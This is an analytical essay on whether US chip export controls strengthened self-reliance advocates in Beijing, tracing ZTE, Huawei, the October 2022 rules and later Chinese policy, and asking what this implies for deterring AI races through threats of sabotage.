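# Chinese techno-nationalism after US chip export controls, and what it suggests about reactions to threats of AI sabotage

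## The claim that foreign pressure strengthens advocates of self-reliance

Techno-nationalism, the view that a nation's security and standing depend on mastering key technologies at home, is an old idea in China. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Critics have argued ever since that the restrictions strengthened techno-nationalists in Beijing. They say Washington meant to slow China down but also settled a debate inside the Chinese government in favour of doing without foreign technology. The usual reply is that Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, had already settled that debate.

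Some strategists propose deterring states from racing to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If losing access to chips hardened opinion in Beijing, threats of sabotage might do the same, although an embargo is different from an attack.

### How an advanced chip is made, and where the chokepoints lie

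An advanced chip is a small piece of silicon carrying tens of billions of transistors, which are microscopic switches. Engineers at a design firm such as Nvidia lay out the circuit with specialised software, often using ready-made blocks of circuitry licensed from companies such as Britain's Arm. Most design firms own no factory, so they send the design to a foundry, a plant that makes chips to other companies' orders. The largest foundry company by far is TSMC in Taiwan. At the foundry, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern in and lay down new material. The foundry repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months, building up the chip in layers. Cutting, testing and packaging follow, and AI chips get their stacks of very fast memory during packaging.

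The chip industry labels each manufacturing generation by its process node, a figure in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced generation, with more transistors in the same area.

AI needs advanced chips because training a large model consists mostly of multiplying enormous tables of numbers, and a chip with more arithmetic units can do more of those multiplications at once. Smaller transistors make room for more units and use less electricity per calculation. A developer stuck with older chips can link more of them together, but then uses more power and loses time moving data between chips. An embargo on the best chips therefore makes AI slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible.

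A chokepoint is a product or machine that few suppliers make, so whoever controls it can cut others off. The Chinese term is 卡脖子, "stuck neck", which suggests a hand around the throat. The clearest example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest chip patterns and which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Chip design software is another, because a handful of firms with close ties to the United States dominate it. Tiffert reports in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* that in the early 2020s, Chinese-made equipment covered the whole manufacturing process only down to the 90-nanometre node, while TSMC was moving to 3 nanometres. SMIC, China's largest foundry company, could make much finer chips than that, but only on imported machines. China bought nearly 35 percent of the world's chips by value in 2021, while companies with headquarters there produced about 6.6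 percent of what the country consumed.

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. The US also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which gives its controls a wide reach because practically every advanced foundry uses American machines. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which companies may sell controlled goods only with a licence.

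### Who decides in Beijing, and who disagrees

According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, "the party decides policy, the state implements policy." Xi leads the Communist Party, the state and the military, and Party commissions below him cover the main areas of policy. One of these, the Central Science and Technology Commission, was created in 2023. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) explains that it took over the top-level design of technology policy from the State Council, China's cabinet. Ministries then turn Party decisions into plans, rules and budgets. Funding comes through local governments, state banks and the Big Fund, the central state fund for chips, for which the government raised money in 2014, 2019 and 2024. Firms such as SMIC and the telecoms company Huawei do the engineering.

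These bodies have not always wanted the same thing. Self-reliance advocates are the officials, scholars and firms who want foreign technology replaced even at high cost. Integrationists prefer to stay in global supply chains and buy the best technology available. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) places the state planning commission and the People's Liberation Army in the security-minded camp, and the ministries of commerce and foreign affairs in the camp that looked to gain from globalisation. Private technology companies mostly sided with the integrationists out of commercial interest. *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (Segal, 2021) describes how they bought the best components, often American ones, and ignored or resisted officials who pressed them to buy "secure and controllable" Chinese substitutes.

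Nearly everyone in Chinese politics endorses self-reliance in some sense, so its advocates and their opponents are not clearly separate groups. The meaning of the phrase has always been flexible. Zhou Enlai, Mao Zedong's premier, said in 1962 that it did not oblige China to make everything itself. Nationalists don't all belong to the same camp either. The South China Morning Post reported that Wang Xiaodong, who made his name as a co-author of the ultranationalist bestseller *Unhappy China*, urged Beijing to do whatever it took to avoid a full break with the American economy, even if that meant humiliation.

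Differences among top leaders are harder to interpret. In July 2019 the premier, Li Keqiang, promised more openness to foreign companies at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian and did not mention self-reliance. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *A long march to high-tech self-reliance would hold back China* contrasts this with Xi's talk of being forced onto "the road of self-reliance". But Li was speaking to foreign investors, and a premier would probably talk of openness to them whatever he thought.

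### The memory of being cut off

Chinese techno-nationalism draws its emotional force mainly from what schoolbooks call the century of humiliation, the period from the Opium Wars to 1949 when better-armed foreigners repeatedly invaded China. Tiffert describes a "never again" mentality, more prominent under Xi, based on the belief that technological weakness caused those defeats and that American export controls are an attempt to repeat them.

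The People's Republic then acquired its own grievances. The United States and its allies embargoed strategic goods during the Korean War. The Soviet Union withdrew its aid and thousands of technical advisers around 1960. Western governments imposed sanctions after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Feigenbaum (2017) argues in *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* that the Soviet cut-off in particular persuaded Mao and his colleagues to end dependence on foreigners for good. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who ran the nuclear weapons and missile programmes, compared new materials, precision instruments and heavy equipment to the rice, oil and salt that no household can do without.

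Feigenbaum also describes a 1961 episode that looks like an early instance of the pattern critics of export controls have in mind, although China's leaders were reacting to Japan's technical progress and nobody had cut them off from anything Japanese. During a famine, China's military industries were split between supporters of conventional weapons and basic technologies and supporters of strategic weapons and research near the frontier. A secret report on Japan's progress circulated among the leadership and shifted the balance towards the second group, with Mao's backing.

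Naughton and colleagues also count three times before 2023 when Beijing set up a powerful central body for technology, each after a shock from abroad: in 1962 after the split with Moscow, in 1989 after the Western sanctions, and in 1999 after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They treat the commission of 2023 as the fourth such body.

Between the shocks, from the 1980s, China invited foreign investment and bought foreign technology on a vast scale. Even the long-term science plan of 2006, with its slogan of "indigenous innovation", kept international links at the centre of policy, according to East Asia Forum's *Embattled China seeks greater technological self-reliance* (2021). This history can support either side of the argument, since Beijing reacted to pressure but also kept its ambition for self-reliance as leaders and circumstances changed.

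### The causal claim and its rival

Put in order, the claim that pressure strengthens the self-reliance advocates runs as follows.

1. A foreign government cuts off a technology, or threatens to, and dependence on it looks more dangerous than before.
2. The danger discredits the officials and firms who had argued that dependence was safe.
3. Their rivals gain money, posts and the leader's ear.
4. Concessions to the foreign government become harder, because the people now in charge distrust any deal that would restore the old dependence.

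Tan and colleagues give the most careful account of the early steps. They call such events "knowledge shocks", surprises that reveal a vulnerability and give a leader a cause around which to unite quarrelling agencies. They looked for these shocks by counting certain terms, month by month, in 482,220 articles on science and technology published in Chinese official newspapers between 2005 and 2021. Words about information security rose after June 2013, when Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance. Words such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" rose from April 2018, when Washington barred the telecoms firm ZTE from buying American components. More tellingly, concern about being cut off spread to economic, industrial and general papers after 2018. Before then it had appeared mainly in security publications, and only occasionally. New central bodies and policy documents followed each shock,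 which suggests that more than vocabulary changed.

Official newspapers print what the Party wants its cadres to hear, so word counts measure the Party's instructions better than people's convictions. The data also stop ten months before the October 2022 controls. The study does not test whether concessions became harder, which is the part of the claim that matters most to anyone hoping to negotiate with Beijing.

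Foreign pressure can also increase self-reliance without any official winning an argument for it. A company that loses its American supplier has to find another, and the nearest one may be Chinese. Segal observed in 2021 that American restrictions had aligned Chinese firms' incentives with industrial policy, which years of official urging had failed to do. *Mind the Gap*, a survey of Chinese academics' writing on decoupling (the separation of the American and Chinese economies), found some who predicted that American moves would make China more self-reliant and perhaps more state-led.

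The rival explanation is that Xi had already decided on self-reliance, and the conflict with the United States reinforced that decision. Borst, in *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive*, describes Xi as a strong advocate of self-reliance from the day he took office, who wanted China to master "core technologies" because foreigners might one day withdraw theirs. Borst does not dispute that American pressure sped up the drive, only that it set the direction.

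Tan and colleagues answer that the newspapers show no immediate change after Xi took power in late 2012. They add that in March 2013 he was still urging scientists to draw on foreign as well as domestic resources, and that he began to mention information security in speeches only that August, during the Snowden disclosures. But they concede that his early speeches already stressed control of core technologies, which narrows the disagreement. Xi seems to have wanted mastery of key technologies from the start, and the shocks seem to have made the goal urgent and brought reluctant agencies into line. How much the shocks contributed remains unclear.

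If foreign pressure merely confirmed Xi's course toward self-reliance, American restraint would have won little support for self-restraint in Beijing, and the controls did no great political harm. If pressure was the main reason for that course, the harm was real, though a supporter of controls can accept this and still hold that keeping the best chips out of Chinese hands justified it.

### Four tests

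Four questions help to tell the two explanations apart in any given case.

| Test | If pressure strengthened the advocates | If Xi had already chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: did policy depart from its earlier trend? | A visible break soon after the pressure | The earlier trend carries on |
| People and bodies: did advocates gain posts, budgets or powers? | New gains after the pressure | They held most of these beforehand |
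| Opponents: did integrationists convert or fall silent? | They argue openly until the pressure, then stop | They had lost their influence earlier |
| Release: did policy soften when the pressure eased? | Some softening, unless the advocates have dug in | No softening |

Dates can mislead about causes when several things happen at once. *Why a more inward-looking China is bad news for the world economy* (Chatham House, 2022) points out that Western sanctions on Russia in 2022 gave Beijing a separate reason to fear dependence. Those sanctions came months before the chip rules. Big decisions also take years to prepare. Naughton and colleagues date the formal redesign to 2018, so the technology commission may not have been a response to the October 2022 rules, even though it appeared five months after them. The trend itself is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as indigenous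 innovation and which companies are really Chinese, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* (2023).

Secrecy makes new posts and powers hard to trace. Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair the Central Science and Technology Commission, but state media later named the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang as its chair. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, pieced together some of its work from disclosures by provincial governments and ministries, including its approval of a megaproject for deep-earth mining. He found almost no public mention of it in connection with chips or AI, where its role matters most, but thought it was almost certainly active there in secret. Outsiders can therefore know that a body exists without knowing whether it moved any money towards chips.

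Silence is especially hard to interpret. In early 2022 an institute at Peking University published a study concluding that China would lose more than the United States from a technological split. The study was removed within a week. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* quoted a notice that it had been "deleted by the author", and the institute gave no reason. The researchers may have changed their minds, been frightened by the attention, or received an order. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, reports that censors have removed articles urging the government to let in foreign AI tools. Tan and colleagues admit that one can rarely tell officials who were persuaded from officials who lost out. They suggest that the difference may not matter much, since the apparent consensus is the same, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens next. Officials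 who were persuaded will go on supporting self-reliance after the danger has passed, whereas integrationists who are only keeping quiet may speak up again.

The release test is more informative if policy softens once the pressure eases, because that would count heavily against the idea that Xi's mind was made up. If policy does not soften, the result fits either explanation, since advocates who gained power under pressure have good reason to keep it. Chinese officials also know that Washington can reverse any easing. A firm that has lost its supplier once may well keep paying for a domestic substitute long after the ban has ended.

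## Self-reliance before 2022: Made in China 2025, ZTE and Huawei

China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, so the October 2022 controls do not account for everything Beijing did afterwards. Their effect is how far they moved China from the course it was already on, though earlier American pressure had also done much to set that course.

### The plans of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry, and a few months later the government launched the first phase of the Big Fund. Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to move Chinese manufacturing into high technology, followed in May 2015 and included chips among its priorities. By 2025, Chinese suppliers were to provide 70 percent of the core components and basic materials that the country's factories needed. Engineers at the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted a companion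 roadmap that autumn, with market-share targets for particular kinds of chip. American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* (spring 2021) treats these as aspirations, since the engineers ignored market forces and Chinese companies were nowhere near the targets.

No foreign government had cut off China's chip supply when officials wrote these plans. That fits the view that Xi had already chosen self-reliance, but the guidelines came a year after the Snowden disclosures, so they don't prove it. The plans also allowed for plenty of foreign involvement. The Big Fund helped pay for mergers and acquisitions in the industry, until American resistance to Chinese investment hardened late in Barack Obama's presidency.

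Chinese industrial policy also helped bring on the American restrictions that Chinese planners later cited as a reason to do more. That policy, including the Big Fund, featured prominently in the US trade representative's report of March 2018, which became the centre of the trade dispute between the two countries.

### ZTE, April 2018

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, recounts what happened to it in *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. The company had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran, in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty in March 2017 and paid a $1.2 billion fine. Early in 2018 American officials found that it had broken the settlement and made false statements to them, and in April the Commerce Department barred American companies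 from supplying it for seven years. International telecoms standards specify many American chips, so ZTE could not buy substitutes elsewhere. Production stopped, and within months ZTE, which had been profitable and growing fast, was close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it after Xi personally asked him to.

In July 2018 Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. Liu Yadong, the paper's editor, complained that exaggerated claims had deceived the leadership about the country's technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader*. People like Liu used the ZTE affair to argue that China was weak, a different message from triumphant nationalism.

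That November a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told members of the national legislature that China had to learn from the "disaster" and stop relying on imported high-end chips. By then Xi was also talking publicly about self-reliance, although state media cut the phrase from their international editions. Chinese companies began stockpiling chips and chipmaking machines with government money. Foreign executives told CSIS that they called these purchases "non-market demand" because the buyers were not thinking about profit.

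American Affairs reports that after a meeting in April 2018 the leadership began a five-year programme to replace foreign hardware and software, most of it American, in critical information systems. Planning may have begun before the ban, which came only in the middle of that month, since a programme of that size probably took some time to prepare. Officials later widened the programme because of what had happened to ZTE and Huawei, and told large state-owned telecoms companies to start phasing out American chips. They did not ask the companies to give up Japanese, South Korean, European or Taiwanese chips, so self-reliance at this stage mostly meant doing without American suppliers.

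The ban on ZTE lasted only about three months, and Beijing did not relax when it ended. This is weak evidence about how China responds to easing, because US pressure continued. In October 2018, Washington added the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List.

### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

Huawei was a much bigger target, and Washington restricted it in stages. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. Huawei could still design chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and have TSMC make them. By then, some of HiSilicon's phone and network chips were as good as those of Western leaders such as Qualcomm.

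A year later the department extended its rules to foreign-made chips that depended on American technology, and TSMC, Huawei's foundry, stopped supplying the company in September 2020. In August 2020 the department closed the remaining loopholes, so any chip company that used American technology needed a licence before working for Huawei (Taipei Times, 2020). Synopsys, an American supplier of chip design software, had also suspended its cooperation with Huawei.

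Beijing's response included new laws and more money for chipmakers. Tan and colleagues count an export control law, a counter-sanctions law and two sets of counter-sanctions regulations, all between 2020 and 2021. Officials had proposed some of these within two weeks of Huawei's addition to the US Entity List. The government raised the second phase of the Big Fund in 2019. In July 2020 SMIC raised nearly $8 billion ahead of its listing on a new Shanghai stock market for technology companies. Regulators had pushed the market through at Xi's request. That summer the State Council issued Document No. 8, which exempted qualifying chipmakers at 28 nanometres or finer from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Three scholars quoted by CSIS thought the document "essentially advocated unlimited support for semiconductor projects".

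Xi's language had become much stronger by September 2020, when he gave a speech comparing the urgency of technological independence to that of the nuclear weapons programme. That April he had told a Party economic commission that China should make international production chains more dependent on it, to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies.

None of this solved Huawei's immediate problem. In late 2020 the company was planning a plant in Shanghai that would use no American machines. The plant was to start with 45-nanometre chips, a technology about fifteen years behind the industry's leaders and useless for a modern smartphone.

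### Which shock turned policy

Tan and colleagues try to explain why China's attitude changed. Liberal theories of international relations predict that a rising country will become more open as it benefits from trade, while realist theories predict that it will distrust dependence throughout its rise. China followed the liberal prediction for about three decades and then moved towards the realist one, so neither theory accounts for the change.

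In their explanation, nobody can calculate the risk of depending on foreign technology, because the critical weakness may lie deep inside a product that no single company or ministry fully understands. Agencies can therefore disagree about the risk until a knowledge shock gives the leader a reason to bring them into line.

Their word counts came from a database of more than 650 official newspapers. They kept only articles with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title, and dropped those that mentioned Covid-19. The counts rose after the Snowden leaks and again after the ZTE ban, and terms about being cut off spiked again when the US added Huawei to the Entity List.

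Use of the phrases "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" levelled off and then declined from 2018. Before the ban, Science and Technology Daily had used them far more than the language of decoupling, but afterwards it sometimes used the language of decoupling more. Calls for a "whole-of-nation system", in which the state directs companies, laboratories and researchers towards one goal, surged from the middle of 2018.

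Since newspapers might only be repeating slogans, the team also searched documents from the Party's Central Committee, the legislature and the State Council. Use of the same terms jumped there too. After Snowden, Xi became chair of a new leading group on network security in 2014, and a network security law followed in 2016. After ZTE, officials began finding chokepoints well beyond electronics, in seeds, farm machinery and deep-sea exploration. The change is clearest in the five-year plans before and after the ban. Xi connected technology with national security only once in his speech on the plan released in 2016, but for the next plan he called security "a prerequisite for development".

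One article the team quotes is close to direct evidence that the ban and the Huawei listing discredited the integrationists. In 2019 a writer in the Economic Information News recalled "some views" that a country in a globalised economy need not master every key technology. The writer called this an illusion and cited the "targeted attacks" on Chinese industries as proof.

The study's monthly word count can't separate the effect of the ZTE ban from that of the emerging trade war, because the ban came only a month after the American trade report. Many articles from that April name the ban, which helps distinguish the two. The evidence that Beijing was surprised is weaker. Tan and colleagues argue that China would have updated its export and sanctions laws earlier if it had expected American coercion, but governments neglect old laws for many reasons.

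If the study is right, Chinese policy changed direction twice, first when the Snowden disclosures made officials afraid of being spied on, and again when the ZTE case made them afraid of being cut off. The second fear matters more for chips. According to the study's theory, a shock changes policy by giving officials new information. The data do not cover the October 2022 controls, but by then officials had known for four years that Washington could cripple a large Chinese company by withholding chips, so the main lesson of the controls was not new. Officials could still learn from them that the United States would act against the whole country and not just against firms it accused of wrongdoing.

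Allen uses different evidence (the chokepoint series, the leaders' speeches and the changes in subsidies) but also concludes that the "decisive moment" for China's chip strategy was April 2018. He thinks China's reaction to the October 2022 controls looked muted at first because much of it was already under way. He quotes a senior American official who said that, on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American and allied technology was "already an eleven" before the controls.

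Allen therefore concludes that if China was going to pursue independence no matter what, the Biden administration had little left to lose by imposing controls and could concentrate on making the Chinese strategy fail. This is a serious defence of the controls, but an official of the government that imposed them had a strong motive to believe it. Even when leaders are fully committed, budgets can still grow and private companies can still become more patient. CSIS itself accepts that the timing, breadth and sophistication of the controls surprised Beijing.

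Allen thinks the 2022 controls did little political damage because the ZTE ban and the measures that followed had already done it, so he concedes most of what the critics say about pressure in general.

### The argument inside China

But people in China still disagreed about how far self-reliance should go. The best-known sceptic was Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and one of twelve experts on a commission advising the government's leading group on chips. In November 2020 he told an industry summit in Shenzhen that enthusiasm for "All Made in China" was "getting too hot".

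His slides, which the host AspenCore (2020) put online, are blunter than that remark. He argued that China had joined the global technology system and could not turn back, and that a forced separation would hurt others and help no one. He warned against "extremism" and closed development. Under that heading he quoted, apparently as an example, a passage from Chinese websites claiming that the country's industry could be paralysed in a day without home-grown products. He ended by urging his audience to learn humbly from the American chip industry and to stop rushing into projects.

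Plenty of evidence supported his last point. That autumn, the state planning commission had complained about companies entering the chip business with no experience, technology or talent, and a costly foundry project in Wuhan was collapsing. But in the same slides Wei praised China's new memory-chip makers and called for more companies that both design and manufacture chips, so he was not arguing for continued dependence. He also spoke for an industry with an interest in open trade, since Chinese design firms relied on TSMC.

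Echo Zhao, one of the summit's organisers, told EE Times (2020) that the speech was "more like an education for the media and the authorities". She said that after the Huawei listing even her retired parents followed semiconductor news, and some media were stirring up national feeling and demanding that everything be "independent and controllable". Her account suggests that people who knew the industry largely agreed with Wei, and that the pressure for self-reliance came from outside it.

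After October 2022 Wei adopted the official vocabulary, but through 2023 he kept voicing most of his objections, and his standing probably let him say things that others could not. In March 2023 he said that some countries were trying to keep China at the bottom of the value chain, and that it was "on the right path of self-reliance" (Yuan, 2023). Three months later he was calling for the "re-globalization" of the chip industry (Li, 2023), and he repeated the call in September. That November Liang and Lin, in *China chip industry expert warns against blind pursuit of import substitution*, reported a warning much like the one he had given in 2020. By September 2025, when he spoke at a forum in Singapore, the outlook was worse, and the title of Caixin Global's *Two Systems May Emerge as Global Chip Supply Chain Fractures* (2025) refers to the separation he had argued against.

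A Peking University study in early 2022 found that China would lose more than the United States from a technological split, and its publication tested how much others could say. Normile (2022), in *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China's technological weaknesses*, describes an eight-page summary of the research, which was led by Wang Jisi, one of China's leading experts on the United States. The study compared the two countries in information technology, AI and aerospace, and found China behind in most fields, level in a few and ahead in very few. According to Asia Times (2022), it recommended more academic exchange and technology cooperation.

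The institute posted the summary on 30 January and removed it that Thursday, the day before the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing. By then media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had picked it up. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* suggests that leaders disliked the doubt it cast on their national plans, but this is a guess, and foreign headlines on the eve of the Games would explain the timing just as well. Wang was not silenced, and in January 2023 he again wrote that the United States kept critical advantages overall, in *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang 2023), an English article on a Peking University website.

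The institute withdrew the study eight months before the October controls. Integrationists could still speak up in 2020 and 2022, but policy was going against them, and speaking too plainly in Chinese already carried some risk. If they became quieter later, the controls were not the only reason.

### How much was already in motion

Chinese engineers were also making progress before the controls. A spring 2021 article in American Affairs predicted that Chinese manufacturing would stay at around 14 nanometres without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government was blocking under American pressure. The article predicted that SMIC might use its older lithography machines to make some layers at 7 nanometres, but would struggle to get enough working chips from each wafer. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they work, identified a 7-nanometre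 SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.

The chip was small and simple, and nobody outside SMIC knew what share of those it made worked. SMIC had also used imported equipment, so the chip was not much of an achievement in self-reliance. But it appeared three months before the October controls, and about nineteen months after Washington had put SMIC on the Entity List to keep it from making chips below ten nanometres. Huawei's return to advanced phones in 2023 therefore built on a manufacturing process that SMIC already had.

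Sales give a rougher measure. According to Wei's slides, Chinese companies' share of China's chip market rose from 14.9 percent in 2013 to 29.5 percent in 2019. These figures are far higher than estimates based on where chips are made, apparently because he counted chips that Chinese firms designed and foreign foundries produced. The share jumped by six points in 2019, the first full year after the ZTE ban, but partly because the market shrank. Chinese firms' sales grew by about 15 percent that year, more slowly than in any of the previous five. Caixin Global put the domestic share at about 50 percent in 2025. If Wei and Caixin measured the same thing, which is uncertain, the share rose by about 15 points in the six years to 2019 and by about 20 in the six years after. That is a modest acceleration for a period that includes both the Huawei measures and the October 2022 controls.

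Chinese firms' shares were below these averages in the products that mattered most. In 2020 Wei put their share at under half a percent for server processors and for the main kinds of memory chip. In graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, American Affairs found that Chinese companies had not gained a significant share of the market. It also judged that most Chinese firms with ambitions abroad would keep buying the best technology available, whatever Beijing wanted.

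By October 2022, most of the government's self-reliance policy was in place, including the goal, the tax breaks, the legal weapons and two of the three rounds of the Big Fund. Private companies had changed much less and still preferred foreign chips where they could get them, and the market for AI chips had barely changed. Any effect of the October controls should show up mainly there, and in how much more the government was prepared to spend.

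## The October 2022 controls and the response in Beijing

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published two rules that cut China off from the best AI chips and from much of what it would need to make its own. The rules covered the whole country, whereas earlier American measures had mostly punished individual companies such as ZTE and Huawei.

### What the rules restricted

The main rule required companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips, computers that contained them, or controlled goods meant for a Chinese supercomputer (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). It also covered foreign-made chips that depended on American technology, so Chinese designers could not simply ask TSMC to make equivalents.

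Exporters needed a licence to send chipmaking machines to any Chinese factory that made sufficiently advanced chips. The threshold was roughly the 16-nanometre node for logic chips, which do the calculating, and the rule set similar thresholds for the two main kinds of memory chip. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such a factory develop or make chips.

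The bureau justified the rules by saying that China used these chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. But three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Covington's *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, connected the rules with that speech and described them as a new approach to "technology containment". Some Chinese officials also called the policy containment.

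According to Allen's CSIS report, the controls changed US policy in two ways. Washington had previously restricted chips based on who would use them and for what, but now it considered only whether they were going to China. It had also raised its limits every few years as the technology improved, which let China advance while remaining behind. The Biden administration intended to keep the limits fixed so that China would fall further behind as other countries advanced.

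The October 2022 controls covered an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia soon sold China versions with slower links, which by one estimate reduced performance by less than 10 percent. A revision in October 2023 covered those chips as well, and another in December 2024 extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own restrictions on chipmaking machines in March 2023. The Trump administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations in March 2025, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

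In 2023, Chinese companies could also legally put restricted chips in a subsidiary abroad and use them over the internet. People's Daily Online reported in *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) that American guidance of May 2026 required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the company was located.

### First moves

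At first Beijing did little. It complained in diplomatic meetings and brought a case at the World Trade Organization. Officials reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new chip subsidies, but in January 2023 Bloomberg's Chinese sources said the plan was on hold. If the controls had just persuaded Beijing to pursue self-reliance, it probably would not have put the plan on hold within three months.

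Beijing retaliated that spring. Chinese antitrust officials slowed or blocked nearly every merger involving an American chip company. The cyberspace regulator opened a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, and in May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. Allen considers these steps more serious than anything Beijing did over ZTE. He thinks Beijing meant them to deter further American action and was now willing to hurt itself somewhat to hurt the United States. The October rules seem to have changed Chinese behaviour at least in this respect.

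Xi's vocabulary changed less, because he had already compared technological independence with the nuclear weapons programme in 2020, but he did become more specific. In early 2023 he asked a crane manufacturer's delegation whether all the chips in its crane were made locally. In July 2026 he told a meeting of scientists to speed up self-reliance and take "more forceful measures", according to China Daily's *Xi calls for advancing sci-tech innovation* (2026).

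He sounded more confident in that speech than in 2018, when he had talked about foreigners forcing China onto the road of self-reliance. He now described a country moving from taking part in world science to leading it. Outside researchers noticed the same confidence in that year's five-year plan. One of them, Meicen Sun, said in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier Chinese policymakers had still been thinking about catching up. Fear of being cut off can explain the push for self-reliance in 2018, but by 2026 leaders could also point to some successes.

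### Who gained authority

The main institutional change was the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023. Naughton and colleagues describe it as directing China's response to American sanctions. It absorbed several older coordinating groups under the State Council, and unlike them it can issue binding documents in its own name. Sui Jigang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the official reasoning, arguing that core technologies involve so many laboratories, factories and ministries that only a body with real political authority can make them work together.

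The premier and the State Council lost power to this Party body, but they had begun losing it before the October rules. Li Keqiang, then premier, chaired the most important of the older groups. In 2018 Liu He, a vice-premier close to Xi, became its deputy head, and the group's office moved from the State Council to the science ministry. Naughton and his co-authors think these changes clearly reduced the premier's direct influence.

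Ding Xuexiang was the most visible beneficiary. He had been Xi's chief of staff for a decade and a materials researcher before that. Outsiders did not learn that he headed the commission until mid-2024, more than a year after its creation, the South China Morning Post reported. He was still speaking for the policy in July 2026, when he called for mobilising resources nationwide for breakthroughs in core technologies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

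The commission's role in chips is still mostly inferred, though Goodrich notes that its provincial counterparts put "bottleneck" technologies first. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) says state media have identified Ding as the man in charge of the country's semiconductor strategy. However, no outside observer has shown which decisions about chips the commission made.

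Huawei also gained authority that is unusual for a private company. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it coordinates companies and state institutes employing thousands of engineers across the chip industry, and one of them said its founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. MERICS, a German research institute on China, also calls Huawei the central force in the state's chip effort, but dates its rise to the American sanctions of 2019. China's drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan, also began that year. Huawei is therefore good evidence that American pressure can empower self-reliance advocates, but its rise was mostly a result of the first Trump administration's sanctions.

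### Procurement and the five-year plan

Before 2022, the government's instructions to replace foreign chips in telecoms networks focused on American ones. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. If the report is accurate, the policy had widened, possibly because the Japanese and Dutch restrictions gave Beijing less reason to treat America's allies as safe suppliers. The government had also begun pressing carmakers to buy Chinese chips, which made up only about 5 percent of the chips in Chinese cars in 2023.

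Chinese companies may have needed little pressure from Beijing to avoid American chips. An American chip executive told Allen that Beijing did not need a "no American chips" policy, because Washington's behaviour frightened Chinese firms into avoiding American suppliers wherever they could.

On 12 March 2026 the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030. In it the government promises "unconventional measures" to win "decisive breakthroughs" in a list of technologies that begins with integrated circuits, in the English translation by EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. (Other translators prefer "extraordinary measures".) The plans for chips cover improvements to older nodes, advanced manufacturing, equipment, materials, processors and memory. For AI, the government promises high-performance chips with the basic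 software to run them, and feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. It also wants an "independent, controllable" combination of hardware and software, so that Chinese AI would not depend on American programming tools.

Nobody has explained what the unconventional measures are. In *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the consultancy Trivium China looked for clues in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper. An article there cited American and European chip laws, including their subsidies and local-content rules, as examples of unconventional means. Trivium concluded that officials should feel free to move faster and use more tools. It also found that no document from that year's legislative session openly called for sweeping replacement of foreign technology or huge new subsidies.

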